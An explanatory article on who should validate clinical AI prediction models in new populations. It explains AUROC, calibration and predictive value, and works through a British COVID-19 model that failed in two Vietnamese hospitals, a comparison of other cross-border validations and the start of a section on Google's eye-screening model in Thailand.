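# Who should validate a clinical AI model before it is used in a new population

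## What a new population does to a clinical model, and how the loss is measured

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient (age, blood counts, the pixels of an X-ray) and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a disease now or suffer some event later. These models range from point scores that a doctor can add up on paper to neural networks inside commercial software. Developers fit them to the records of patients at particular hospitals, then offer them to other hospitals, where the patients, equipment and medical practice may differ.

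Suppose a health ministry in a low- or middle-income country is offered computer-aided detection (CAD) software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The vendor has good results from patients in other countries. Before the ministry pays, someone has to find out whether the software works on the people it will X-ray with its own machines. It is not obvious who should do this. The ministry's hospitals have the patients, the vendor has the software and the data behind it, and an outside body might do the testing once for many buyers.

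A systematic review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, cited in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, found that 81% did worse on outside data. Nearly a quarter of the algorithms lost at least 0.1 on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for a perfect score. A COVID-19 model built in Britain also did worse in two Vietnamese hospitals.

Population shift, in the broad sense, is any difference in patients, measurements or care between a model's development and its current use that can change the model's performance. External validation means testing a fixed model on data from a place or time not represented in the data used to build it. When the test data come from the site or programme that will use the model, the test is a local validation.

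### Ranking, thresholds and predicted risks

Every such evaluation needs a reference standard, which is the test or expert judgement treated as the truth. This can be a laboratory culture or the judgement of a panel of doctors, but doctors on a panel do not always agree. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on the same 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on 52 of them.

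The most common headline measure is the AUROC, which some papers call the AUC or c-statistic. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. For example, suppose three ill patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three healthy patients score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one, and the ill patient scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

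To act on a ranking, a clinic needs a threshold, the score above which it flags or refers a patient. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy patients not flagged. With a threshold of 0.55, the six patients above give a sensitivity of two in three and a specificity of three in three. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises sensitivity to three in three but reduces specificity to two in three, because the clinic now flags every ill patient and one healthy one.

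Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10% each, about 20 of them should turn out to have the disease. If only 10 do, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.5 and the model overestimates. A second summary, the calibration slope, tells whether predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.5, two patients whose odds the model puts a hundredfold apart are really only tenfold apart. (Tuberculosis programmes also speak of "threshold calibration", by which they mean choosing a local threshold, a different thing.)

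One of these measures can stay the same while another gets much worse, so a buyer who looks only at the AUROC can miss the change. Halving all six scores in the example leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But the highest score is now 0.45, so a clinic that keeps its threshold of 0.55 flags nobody.

### The same error rates at two disease frequencies

Even if a model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new population, the share of its positive results that are correct changes with the prevalence of the disease. At a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, testing 1,000 people would produce 18 true positives and 294 false positives where 2% have the disease, and 180 true positives and 240 false positives where 20% do. About 6% of positive results would be correct in the first population and 43% in the second.

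| Per 1,000 people tested | 2% have the disease | 20% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 20 | 200 |
| Ill and flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Ill and missed | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 294 | 240 |
| All flagged | 312 | 420 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | about 6% | about 43% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. If *p* is the frequency of disease, it equals (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)). The model flags 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, so a flag triples the odds of disease, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 49 become 3 to 49, and odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4.

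For a health programme, a lower positive predictive value mostly means more money and staff spent on confirmatory tests. The programme needs a little over two of these tests for each case found when prevalence is 20%, and about seventeen when it is 2%. To restore a positive predictive value of 43% in the low-prevalence clinic at the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 97.5%. Changing the threshold is unlikely to achieve this, because raising it lowers sensitivity.

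### What changes when the patients change

The calculation above holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Whether they stay fixed depends on what else has changed, and knowing what causes what helps to work this out. In diagnosis, the disease usually produces the signs, as when pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray. In prognosis, the patient's present characteristics come first and the event follows. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses this distinction to sort the ways two datasets can differ. (It reserves "population shift" for differences in the patients' own characteristics, such as age or genetics, which is narrower than the sense above.) *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) then shows which performance measures should change.

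If a diagnostic model moves to a place with fewer ill people, and the ill and the healthy each look the same as before, its sensitivity, specificity and AUROC cannot change, because sensitivity depends only on the ill patients and specificity only on the healthy ones. Calibration fails because the predicted risks still reflect the old disease frequency. When the new frequency is known, a simple correction is to multiply each patient's predicted odds by the new background odds of disease and divide by the old. For example, if a model from a clinic where 20% of patients are ill gives a patient a 43% risk, the corrected risk in a clinic where 2% are ill is 6%. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, tried a correction for disease frequency on dengue models moved between Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia,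 where the share of patients with dengue ranged from 16% to 61%. It improved calibration in 20 of 28 pairings.

In practice, disease frequency seldom changes alone. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, pooled 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests and found that sensitivity was higher and specificity lower where disease was more common. By their odds ratios, if a test had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter of disease frequency, its sensitivity would be about 85% and its specificity about 81% in the highest. A likely reason is that places with more disease also see more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. But a ministry could not safely use this as a correction factor. Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care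 settings*, compared 13 tests between patients at first contact and patients a doctor had already referred. Sensitivity at first contact ranged from 22 percentage points lower to 30 higher, with no general pattern, though many of the differences were statistically uncertain. The 6% and 43% in the table are therefore best treated as first estimates for a real clinic.

In prognosis, by contrast, a different mix of patients can change a model's AUROC while leaving its calibration intact. Suppose a model that predicts heart attacks from age and diabetes is moved from general practice to a diabetes clinic. If people of the same age and diabetes status have the same risk in both places, a well-calibrated model stays well calibrated. Its AUROC falls because the clinic's patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank by risk, and its error rates at a fixed threshold change with the spread of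 scores. Van Calster's group cite a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on new data, with about a third of the fall due to the new patients being more alike.

All this assumes that the new patients fall within the range of the training data. A model fitted only to data from children has no basis for predictions about sixty-year-olds. The dengue models had only three inputs, one of which was age. Their AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.89 in their original settings and from 0.55 to 0.89 in new ones. When Lu and colleagues restricted the test patients to the ages in the training data, the AUROC rose.

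Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 1,170 external validations of cardiovascular models and found that the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the data did not include calibration.

A newer case fits the theory badly. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model*, trained a model of death after surgery on records from Seoul and from Chengdu, and tested each version on the other hospital's patients. Because the model is prognostic, its calibration should have held. The AUROC fell only from 0.94 and 0.91 to 0.91 and 0.88, but the calibration slopes were between 0.28 and 0.49. Where the model put two patients' odds of death a hundredfold apart, the real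 gap was roughly four- to tenfold. The training may explain part of this, since it gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which can distort predicted risks even at the original hospital. The rest suggests that more than the patient mix differed between the two hospitals. The theory is probably most useful as a baseline, because if a measure changes when the theory predicts it should hold, something other than the mix has changed.

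Differences in equipment and laboratory methods are a likely cause of lost performance. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) studied them with formulas and simulations in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. Suppose a hospital's glucose monitor reads a constant amount higher than the one used to develop the model. If glucose is the model's only input, every reading rises equally, so the patients' ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the predicted risks are now wrong, and if higher glucose raises the predicted risk, the old threshold flags more patients both with and without the disease. Added random error changes the ranking, lowers the AUROC and leaves the predictions too extreme. More precise measurement can also cause problems, because a model fitted to imprecise readings gives them too little weight for a hospital that measures carefully.

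A change in the relation between signs and disease is harder to repair. Fever with a rash is weaker evidence of dengue where Zika also circulates. Local care can also change such a relation. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2024) discusses a 1997 model of death from pneumonia in which asthma seemed to protect patients, because hospitals were more likely to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. In a hospital with no intensive care beds, asthma would probably predict a higher risk of death. This kind of shift can move AUROC, calibration and error rates in either direction, and knowing the local disease frequency does not help. Castro and colleagues see no way to correct for it without strong assumptions about how the relation has changed.

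Sometimes the definition of the outcome differs between populations. Suppose a CAD product flags 40 of the 50 people whom a clinic's doctors consider ill, a sensitivity of 80%. If a second clinic's laboratory test finds 30 more mild cases among the same patients, and the product flags 9 of them, sensitivity falls to 49 out of 80, or 61%, although every patient's score is unchanged. Calibration and AUROC change too. Evaluators can tell how much of the loss is genuine only by applying one definition to both populations.

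Finally, the workflow around the tool can differ, including who gets tested, when, on which machine and what happens next. Van Calster's paper gives the example of a deep-learning model for hip fracture that had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, recent falls and pain, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on factors such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent skill came from how the hospital routed its patients, and those clues would be missing at a hospital with one scanner and no urgent queue. Lasko and colleagues decline to call this cheating, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered the film and why. But a radiologist who moves to a new hospital can ask how things work there, unlike the model.

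Workflow can also stop a tool from helping patients without changing any of the measures. If flagged patients cannot get a confirmatory test, nobody benefits from the tool, even though its sensitivity on stored X-rays is unchanged.

### Whether any model is ever validated

Van Calster and colleagues draw a blunt conclusion from all this variation, and it is in their title. They argue from three premises.

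Patient populations vary, even under identical entry criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Every model was better at ranking patients by risk at the specialist centres.

Measurements also vary, even ones that look simple. Among 2,407 women with an ovarian tumour, about a fifth of the variation in a yes-or-no entry for hormonal therapy was due to which clinician had filled it in. The clinicians disagreed about what the term covered.

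Both also change over time. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, was tested in Britain and Ireland in a study running from 2001 to 2011. At the start, it predicted 5.6% mortality, and the actual figure was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and the actual figure was 2.8%. The AUROC showed no steady decline. A successful model's predictions can also start to look too high because doctors act on its warnings and prevent deaths.

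A single external validation therefore measures performance in one place at one time, and can reveal little about performance elsewhere. Researchers tested one model of COVID-19 mortality on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. On average it overestimated deaths, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.65, but the plausible range for a new cohort ran from 0.23 to 1.89, or from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many. Van Amsterdam adds that if the AUROC and the calibration both hold up in a second hospital, the most likely explanation is that the two hospitals were much alike, so a vendor's successful second validation may be weak evidence about how the model will perform in a third place.

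The premises are hard to dispute, and the conclusion has become close to orthodoxy. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, repeat that no tool is ever "fully validated". But the step from "performance varies" to "never validated" works only if "validated" means good everywhere and for ever. A ministry needs something much narrower: good enough, in these clinics, for this decision, over the next few years. Van Calster and colleagues grant that good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, though still no guarantee, and they recommend a local validation before any site starts to use a model. (Others want sites to repeat it for as long as the model is in use.)

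Someone has to decide when there is enough evidence to use the model in the new population. One rule of thumb for an external validation is at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. At a disease frequency of 20%, that means 500 to 1,000 patients, each with a result from the reference standard. At 2% it means 5,000 to 10,000, which is more than most district hospitals could manage. Waiting for certainty can also harm patients, because meanwhile they get whatever care exists now, which may be very little in a clinic with no radiologist. How much evidence is enough must therefore depend on facts that are not in the model's test results, namely how much harm a missed case or a false alarm does and what care patients would get without the model.

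### Who could run the check

The adopting site is the hospital or health programme that will use the model. Only the site has the patients, machines, staff and record-keeping that the model will be used with. It can track whether flagged patients get a confirmatory test and what the test finds. It normally cannot see the data used to develop the model or how the software works internally, and it knows how the model performs elsewhere only from what others choose to publish. Its own data may contain few confirmed cases, and it cannot check the model's scores for patients who never had the reference test.

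The developer has the training data, the model's score for every patient in it, and the reasons for the chosen threshold. It can also change the model when something is wrong. Its typical check is subgroup testing, which reports performance separately for groups defined by attributes such as age, sex, ethnicity or HIV status. This works only for attributes that were recorded. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that clinics may not routinely assess image quality or a patient's other illnesses, both of which made a considerable difference to performance in that study. The developer has data on a buyer's patients only if the buyer shares it.

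A shared evaluator is an organization, such as a university group, public agency or international body, that tests models it neither makes nor uses. It runs many products on a common dataset with one reference standard and makes the results available to many buyers. It can therefore compare how rival products score the same patients, which no single site or developer can do. Its results cover only those patients, and stored images contain no information about a clinic's workflow. A shared evaluator differs from a registry, which is a public list of models with their described data, intended use and test results. The results in a registry may come from independent testing or may have been submitted by the developer.

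## A British COVID-19 model in two Vietnamese hospitals

During the first waves of COVID-19, hospitals could wait hours for a laboratory (PCR) test to show whether a new patient was infected, but routine blood tests came back sooner. A group at the University of Oxford therefore built a model that estimated the chance of COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, so that staff could decide where to put a patient before the PCR result arrived. In a validation study at an Oxford hospital, the model's result was available a median of almost seven hours before the PCR result.

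Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, then tried the approach on patients from the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City and the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi. They trained their models only on data from Oxford. They matched each of the 701 patients who had a positive PCR test in the first wave with 20 uninfected patients of similar age, drawn from 114,957 hospital visits before the pandemic. Of the three types of model they fitted, a small neural network did best in Vietnam.

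The English hospitals recorded 25 measurements that the model could use. The Vietnamese data came from an intensive care registry with only 14 of them, including temperature, heart rate, haemoglobin and white cell count. The missing measurements included two white-cell counts (eosinophils and basophils) that had strongly influenced the group's earlier models. Yang and colleagues refitted the model using only the 14 shared measurements. This reduced performance even in England, where the AUROC fell from 0.86–0.89 in earlier work to 0.76–0.82.

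They set the threshold to give a sensitivity of about 85% and used it at every site. In the table, the English AUROCs are ranges across the three model types, and all other results are for the neural network.

| Hospital group | Patients | With COVID-19 | AUROC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 8.8% | 0.78–0.80 | 0.718 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | 0.81–0.82 | 0.835 |
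| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | 0.76–0.78 | 0.690 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | 0.77–0.80 | 0.688 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,820 | 74.7% | 0.577 | 0.908 |
| Hanoi | 1,611 | 65.4% | 0.515 | 0.831 |

The model flagged most patients at both hospitals, whether or not they had COVID-19. Its specificity was 0.139 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.159 in Hanoi, where it flagged 83% of the patients with COVID-19 and 84% of those without it. In Ho Chi Minh City, about 76% of flagged patients were infected, compared with 75% of all patients, so a flag gave doctors almost no information. The model's sensitivity was higher there than in Oxford, so a buyer who looked only at sensitivity would have thought it worked better in Ho Chi Minh City.

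### Moving the threshold, rescaling the risks and retraining

The simplest remedy is to choose a new threshold from local data. This can help when a model still ranks patients well but the old threshold is wrong for the new population. Even within England, a single threshold gave sensitivities from 0.69 to 0.84 at hospitals with similar AUROCs, so those hospitals had good reason to set their own. In Hanoi, however, infected and uninfected patients had nearly the same distribution of scores. Raising the threshold would spare more uninfected patients a false positive but miss more infected patients, in almost equal proportion.

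Rescaling the predicted risks would also leave the patients in the same order. The Oxford training set had one infected patient for every 20 uninfected, while the Ho Chi Minh City data had almost three infected for every uninfected one. The standard correction for this difference would multiply every patient's predicted odds of infection by about 59, which might make the average predicted risk about right.

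It is possible to work out roughly how much a new threshold could achieve. If the scores of infected and uninfected patients follow bell curves of equal width, then

specificity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(sensitivity)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold with 85% sensitivity has a specificity of about 56%. At 0.577 the figure is 22%, and at 0.515 it is 16%, when flagging patients at random would give 15%. The formula is an approximation, but it fits these data well. For Ho Chi Minh City it predicts a specificity of 0.146 at the sensitivity that Yang and colleagues observed, and they measured 0.139.

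In one of their experiments, a change in operating point could easily be mistaken for a better model. They filled in the 11 missing measurements by matching each Vietnamese patient to similar English patients and blending those patients' values. Specificity in Ho Chi Minh City rose from 0.139 to 0.465, but sensitivity fell from 0.908 to 0.66, and the AUROC rose only from 0.577 to 0.590. By the formula, the old model would have had a specificity of about 0.45 at that lower sensitivity.

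Improving the ranking requires changing how the model weighs the measurements. Yang and colleagues did this with transfer learning, which starts from the Oxford network's weights and adjusts them on local patients. They retrained the network on half of the earliest 40% of a hospital's patients, used the other half to set a threshold, and tested the result on the later 60%. They also built new networks from scratch on the same local patients. The specificities in the next table are estimates from the formula.

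| Version of the model | AUROC, Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC, Hanoi | Specificity at 85% sensitivity (Ho Chi Minh City / Hanoi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford network, with any threshold or rescaling | 0.577 | 0.515 | 22% / 16% |
| Oxford network retrained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 | 40% / 32% |
| New network built at each hospital | 0.664 | 0.662 | 33% / 33% |

In Ho Chi Minh City, retraining the British model worked better than building a new one from scratch. In Hanoi the two approaches performed about equally, even when the retraining used data from Hanoi's own patients (0.650). The case for starting with the British model is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figure of 0.707. Still, a network retrained at one Vietnamese hospital also performed better than the original at the other, so hospitals might be able to share the work of retraining.

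In Ho Chi Minh City, retraining the model needed data from only about 360 local patients, and setting the threshold needed about 360 more. But a hospital can retrain a network only if the developer shares its weights and the hospital has someone who knows how to do it. The retrained network is also a new model that needs its own test. A hospital would be unlikely to want even the best version, because at 85% sensitivity it would miss 15% of infected patients and put about 60% of uninfected ones on the COVID-19 ward.

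### How much of the failure belongs to the country

Yang and colleagues clearly show that this model failed in these two hospitals. They present the result as evidence about moving models from high-income to lower-income countries, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of income, because the hospitals differed from the English ones in several other ways.

The most visible difference is the frequency of COVID-19, which was 65% to 75% in Vietnam and 4% to 12% in England. That alone would not lower the AUROC, but it is a clue to who the patients were. Both Vietnamese hospitals specialise in infectious diseases, served as designated COVID-19 hospitals and mainly received severe cases, and the study used patients from their intensive care units. Those without COVID-19 typically had another infection. The English data covered people admitted through emergency departments for any reason.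 Yang and colleagues point out that COVID-19 is easier to distinguish from a broken leg than from bacterial pneumonia.

Chest X-ray models have had the same difficulty inside Britain. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from British hospitals and tested them on patients in Leeds. Overall the models did about as well as radiologists, but they routinely failed on complex cases in which the patient had another lung disease. They also did poorly on 852 images from a hospital in Granada. The people who assembled the Spanish collection had picked the images by hand, cropped them, and counted an X-ray as positive only if a positive test fell within a day of it, while the British data allowed several weeks. Spain is a high-income country, so poverty cannot explain the poor results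 in Granada.

The data also came from different periods. The infected patients in the Oxford training set date from the first half of 2020, while the Vietnamese records run to December 2022, by which time both the virus and its treatment had changed. Some Vietnamese entries look like errors. One haemoglobin value, 11 grams per litre, is barely compatible with life and may have been recorded in the wrong units. Yang and colleagues kept such values because they would also occur in daily use. Doubtful diagnoses are a less likely explanation for the low AUROC in Hanoi. Some patients there were counted as infected without a recorded PCR test, but the AUROC was no better among PCR-tested patients, at 0.492.

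Missing measurements cannot explain the gap in the first table, because the English hospitals were also limited to the 14 shared measurements. They are still the difference most plausibly tied to resources, as the Vietnamese hospitals did not routinely run tests such as C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) on admission. Ancestry may also matter, since most of the English patients were white and most of the Vietnamese patients were Southeast Asian, but the datasets lacked the demographic detail to examine it.

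The locally built networks give a rough idea of how much of the loss came from moving the model to Vietnam. On the later 60% of patients in Ho Chi Minh City, the Oxford network had an AUROC of 0.562 and the retrained one 0.707. If 0.80 is the English standard, retraining closed about three-fifths of the gap. In Hanoi, the best local network closed a little over half. The rest of the gap may remain because these 14 measurements separate COVID-19 from other severe infections poorly in any country, or because 360 patients are too few to train on. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

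Researchers could more fairly test how the country affects the model's performance by running it on English patients in an infectious disease unit, or on everyone who arrives at a general emergency department in Vietnam. A health ministry deciding about these two hospitals would not need such a test, because the model does not work there, whatever the cause. The test would matter to a ministry that wanted to use the Vietnamese result to judge a different model or a different kind of hospital.

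### Other models that crossed borders

Models that predict COVID-19 outcomes have performed quite differently in new populations. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, Damen, Arshi and colleagues (2024) tested four of them on 11,338 hospital patients from eight African countries and India, using records hospitals sent to the World Health Organization (WHO). One model came from Britain and three from China, itself a middle-income country. The British model, which predicts death in hospital, had an AUROC of 0.73 where it was built and 0.81 in the nine countries. The AUROC also rose for one of the Chinese models and fell slightly for the other two.

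Part of this may be due to chance, because the developers had little data. One of the Chinese models was developed from data that included only 19 deaths. The new patients may also have been easier to rank by risk. All four models use age, and the middle half of these patients were aged 31 to 58, while the British model was developed in a group with a median age of 71.

However, the predicted risks were inaccurate. For one Chinese model, more than four patients died for every death it predicted. The British model predicted too many deaths on average, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.74, but in a new, similar country the ratio could plausibly fall between 0.10 and 5.70. All four calibration slopes were below 1, and the lowest was 0.37. Damen and colleagues advise against using any of the models in these countries without updating them.

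This problem is the reverse of the one in Vietnam and is easier to fix. Where the model still ranks patients well by risk, a hospital can keep it and use its own patients' outcomes to rescale the risks. But because of the spread between countries, a single correction would not work for all nine.

Damen and colleagues also compare their results with those in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022), a test of some of the same models on 46,914 patients in 18 middle- and high-income countries. One Chinese model had an AUROC of 0.77 and a calibration slope of 0.50 there, against 0.76 and 0.55 in the nine lower-income countries, so it was about equally flawed in both groups. Another ranked patients considerably worse in the richer group, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.84. Neither result suggests that a country's income is a good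 guide to how well a model will perform.

Dementia research suggests the same thing. In *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models*, Stephan, Brain and colleagues (2026) pooled 13 validations of a short risk score called the BDSI and found an average AUROC of 0.72, with similar results in high-income and middle-income countries. Their analysis covers only how well the models rank people by risk, and nobody had validated any of the models in a low-income country.

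A model's performance can drop more between two neighbouring middle-income countries than this one's did between Britain and Vietnam. In *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children*, Sangkaew, Cracknell Daniels and colleagues (2026) built models to predict shock in children with dengue, using data from 2,245 Vietnamese patients, and tested them on 524 children in Bangkok. The AUROC was 11% lower on average in Bangkok, and 17% lower for a broader outcome that included moderate fluid leakage from the blood vessels. For shock, their preferred model's AUROC fell from 0.789 to 0.677, and its calibration slope fell to 0.53.

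The two groups of children differed enough that a statistical model could predict from a child's data which country the child came from, with an AUROC of 0.84. All the Thai children were inpatients, while more than half of the Vietnamese children were outpatients. The Thai records date from 1994 to 2008, before the Vietnamese study began. As in the COVID-19 study, the data from the two countries also differed in who was being treated and when.

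*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of a model that sorts pregnant women by risk. Its developers trained it on public datasets from Asia and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria. The AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865, and the average gap between predicted and observed risks rose from 0.045 to 0.234. Training on one public dataset gave an AUROC of 0.920 in Nigeria and training on another gave 0.816, so the choice of training data affected the AUROC about as much as the move to Nigeria did.

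An AUROC of 0.865 still looks respectable, but among the third of women with the highest blood glucose it was 0.581, with an uncertainty range that includes 0.5, the value expected from guessing. In that group, the model labelled two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk as high-risk. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few records, but a hospital would want to know about this result before using the model on women with diabetes.

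*Evaluating AI-driven precision oncology for breast cancer* (Salazar-Garcés, Morales-Urrutia and colleagues, 2026), a review of breast cancer tools, reports the smallest loss. A model that predicts response to one class of cancer drugs, built on genomic data from the United States, fell from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.980 in Chinese patients. The reviewers count this as a decline, but a hospital would hardly notice it. This is a single model with suspiciously good results in both populations, so it would be unwise to draw broad conclusions from it.

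These falls are hard to compare because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* therefore subtracts 0.5 from both figures before calculating the percentage change. A drop from 0.70 to 0.60 then counts as a loss of half the model's ranking ability.

| Model and move | AUROC at home | AUROC after the move | Change in ranking ability |
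|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 diagnosis, Oxford to Hanoi | about 0.79 | 0.515 | −95% |
| COVID-19 diagnosis, Oxford to Ho Chi Minh City | about 0.79 | 0.577 | −73% |
| Dengue shock, Vietnam to Thailand | 0.789 | 0.677 | −39% |
| Maternal risk, Asian datasets to Nigeria | 0.964 | 0.865 | −21% |
| COVID-19 intensive care, China to nine countries | 0.78 | 0.74 | −14% |
| Breast cancer drug response, United States to China | 0.996 | 0.980 | −3% |
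| COVID-19 death, Britain to nine countries | 0.73 | 0.81 | +35% |

The best and worst results in the table both come from British COVID-19 models tested in lower-income countries. The model that did well used four simple facts (age, oxygen level, breathing rate and smoking) to predict death among people with known or suspected COVID-19. The one that failed was meant to identify COVID-19 among patients with similar illnesses. This difference in task probably matters more than where the models were tested, although two models are not enough to establish that.

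### The average loss

*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026), a review of 171 studies, offers the closest available figure for how much accuracy models already in use lose when they move. Their accuracy averaged 82.9% in the country or city where developers had built them and 74.1% elsewhere. Doctors judging the same cases scored 77.3% and 76.3%, so on average the models outperformed doctors only where they had been built.

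The two averages come from different studies of different models, and some of the moves were only between cities, so the gap of almost nine points does not measure what a model loses when it is moved. The review has very little evidence on lower-income countries, with about eight studies from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income ones. In the lower-middle-income group, the models scored 76.7% and the doctors 82.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

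Other reviews do follow the same model from one dataset to another. In *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.029, but individual results ranged from a small gain to a loss of 0.29. The median fall for the cardiovascular models in Van Calster's paper was 0.12. *Artificial intelligence for women's reproductive health* also reports lower performance in external tests, but warns that its matched comparisons are too few and too varied to estimate the size of the drop.

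A typical loss of 0.03 to 0.12 is a fair guess when nothing else is known about a model. It would be a poor basis for buying one, because the same guess would have applied to both the Oxford network in Hanoi and the British death model in Africa and India.

### Who was in a position to find out

The model's own developers found the failure in Vietnam, working with the hospitals that might have used it. The team came from Oxford, both Vietnamese hospitals and a research unit that Oxford runs in Ho Chi Minh City. The English hospitals had supplied data for the original model. On the Vietnamese side, a registry set up to improve intensive care already held the measurements, so nobody had to collect them for the test. Ethics committees on both sides had approved the use of the records.

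This arrangement avoids most of the limits that a site or a developer faces when acting alone. The partners could see the training data, run the model on local patients, retrain it and compare the results. But the process was slow. The Vietnamese data ended in December 2022 and the paper appeared in September 2024, when few hospitals still needed a quick way to sort COVID-19 patients. Yang and colleagues also note that doctors in Vietnam have usually settled the diagnosis by the time a patient reaches intensive care. The study used readings from admission but did not test whether the model would have changed clinical decisions.

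Tests of this kind are rare. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Of these, 17 tested a model at another place or institution, four more used an independent group of patients, and 136 had no clearly identifiable separate test. Researchers had never externally validated 81 of the 101 gastric cancer models. Chen and colleagues reviewed studies of deployed tools, and only seven included patients from more than one country.

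The WHO study took another approach, in which outsiders tested many developers' models on one pool of patients. Damen and colleagues began with 144 candidate models. They dropped 35 for a high risk of bias and another 94 because the hospitals' records lacked measurements the models needed, such as blood markers or scans, which left 15. For 11 of these, the developers had not published enough information to calculate a patient's risk and did not supply the rest when Damen and colleagues asked.

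## Google's eye-screening model in Thai clinics

Google's model for diabetic eye disease did well on stored photographs from Thailand, and its problems appeared only when nurses used it with patients. The Oxford COVID-19 model's failure in Vietnam, by contrast, was detectable from stored hospital records.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. About 30% of people with diabetes have it, according to an estimate in a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. Doctors usually grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In proliferative disease, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed. Leaking vessels can also make the centre of the retina swell (macular oedema). "Referable" retinopathy generally means moderate or worse. "Vision-threatening" disease means severe or proliferative retinopathy,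 or macular oedema.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) describes how the model passes a photograph of the retina through ten neural networks and combines their results. The model produces a score between 0 and 1 for each level of retinopathy, one for macular oedema, and others for whether the photograph is good enough to grade. The system then uses some thresholds to determine whether to grade the photograph and others to determine the grade. Google trained the model on more than 130,000 images from an American screening collection and Indian hospitals.

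Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok, for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. The health ministry started a national screening programme in 2013 with a target of 60% of people with diabetes, but it reached fewer than 50% each year. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* that results for normal-looking images typically took one to two weeks. MIT Technology Review's article on the project, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), mentions waits of up to ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

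### Stored photographs from thirteen regions

For the first test, Ruamviboonsuk's group picked 7,517 patients at random from the national diabetes registry and retrieved their photographs from 2015 and 2017. The images came from all 13 health regions and many kinds of camera. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, which uses images from the same programme, gives resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. In each region, the ophthalmologist, nurse or technician who normally graded the local photographs graded them again for the study.

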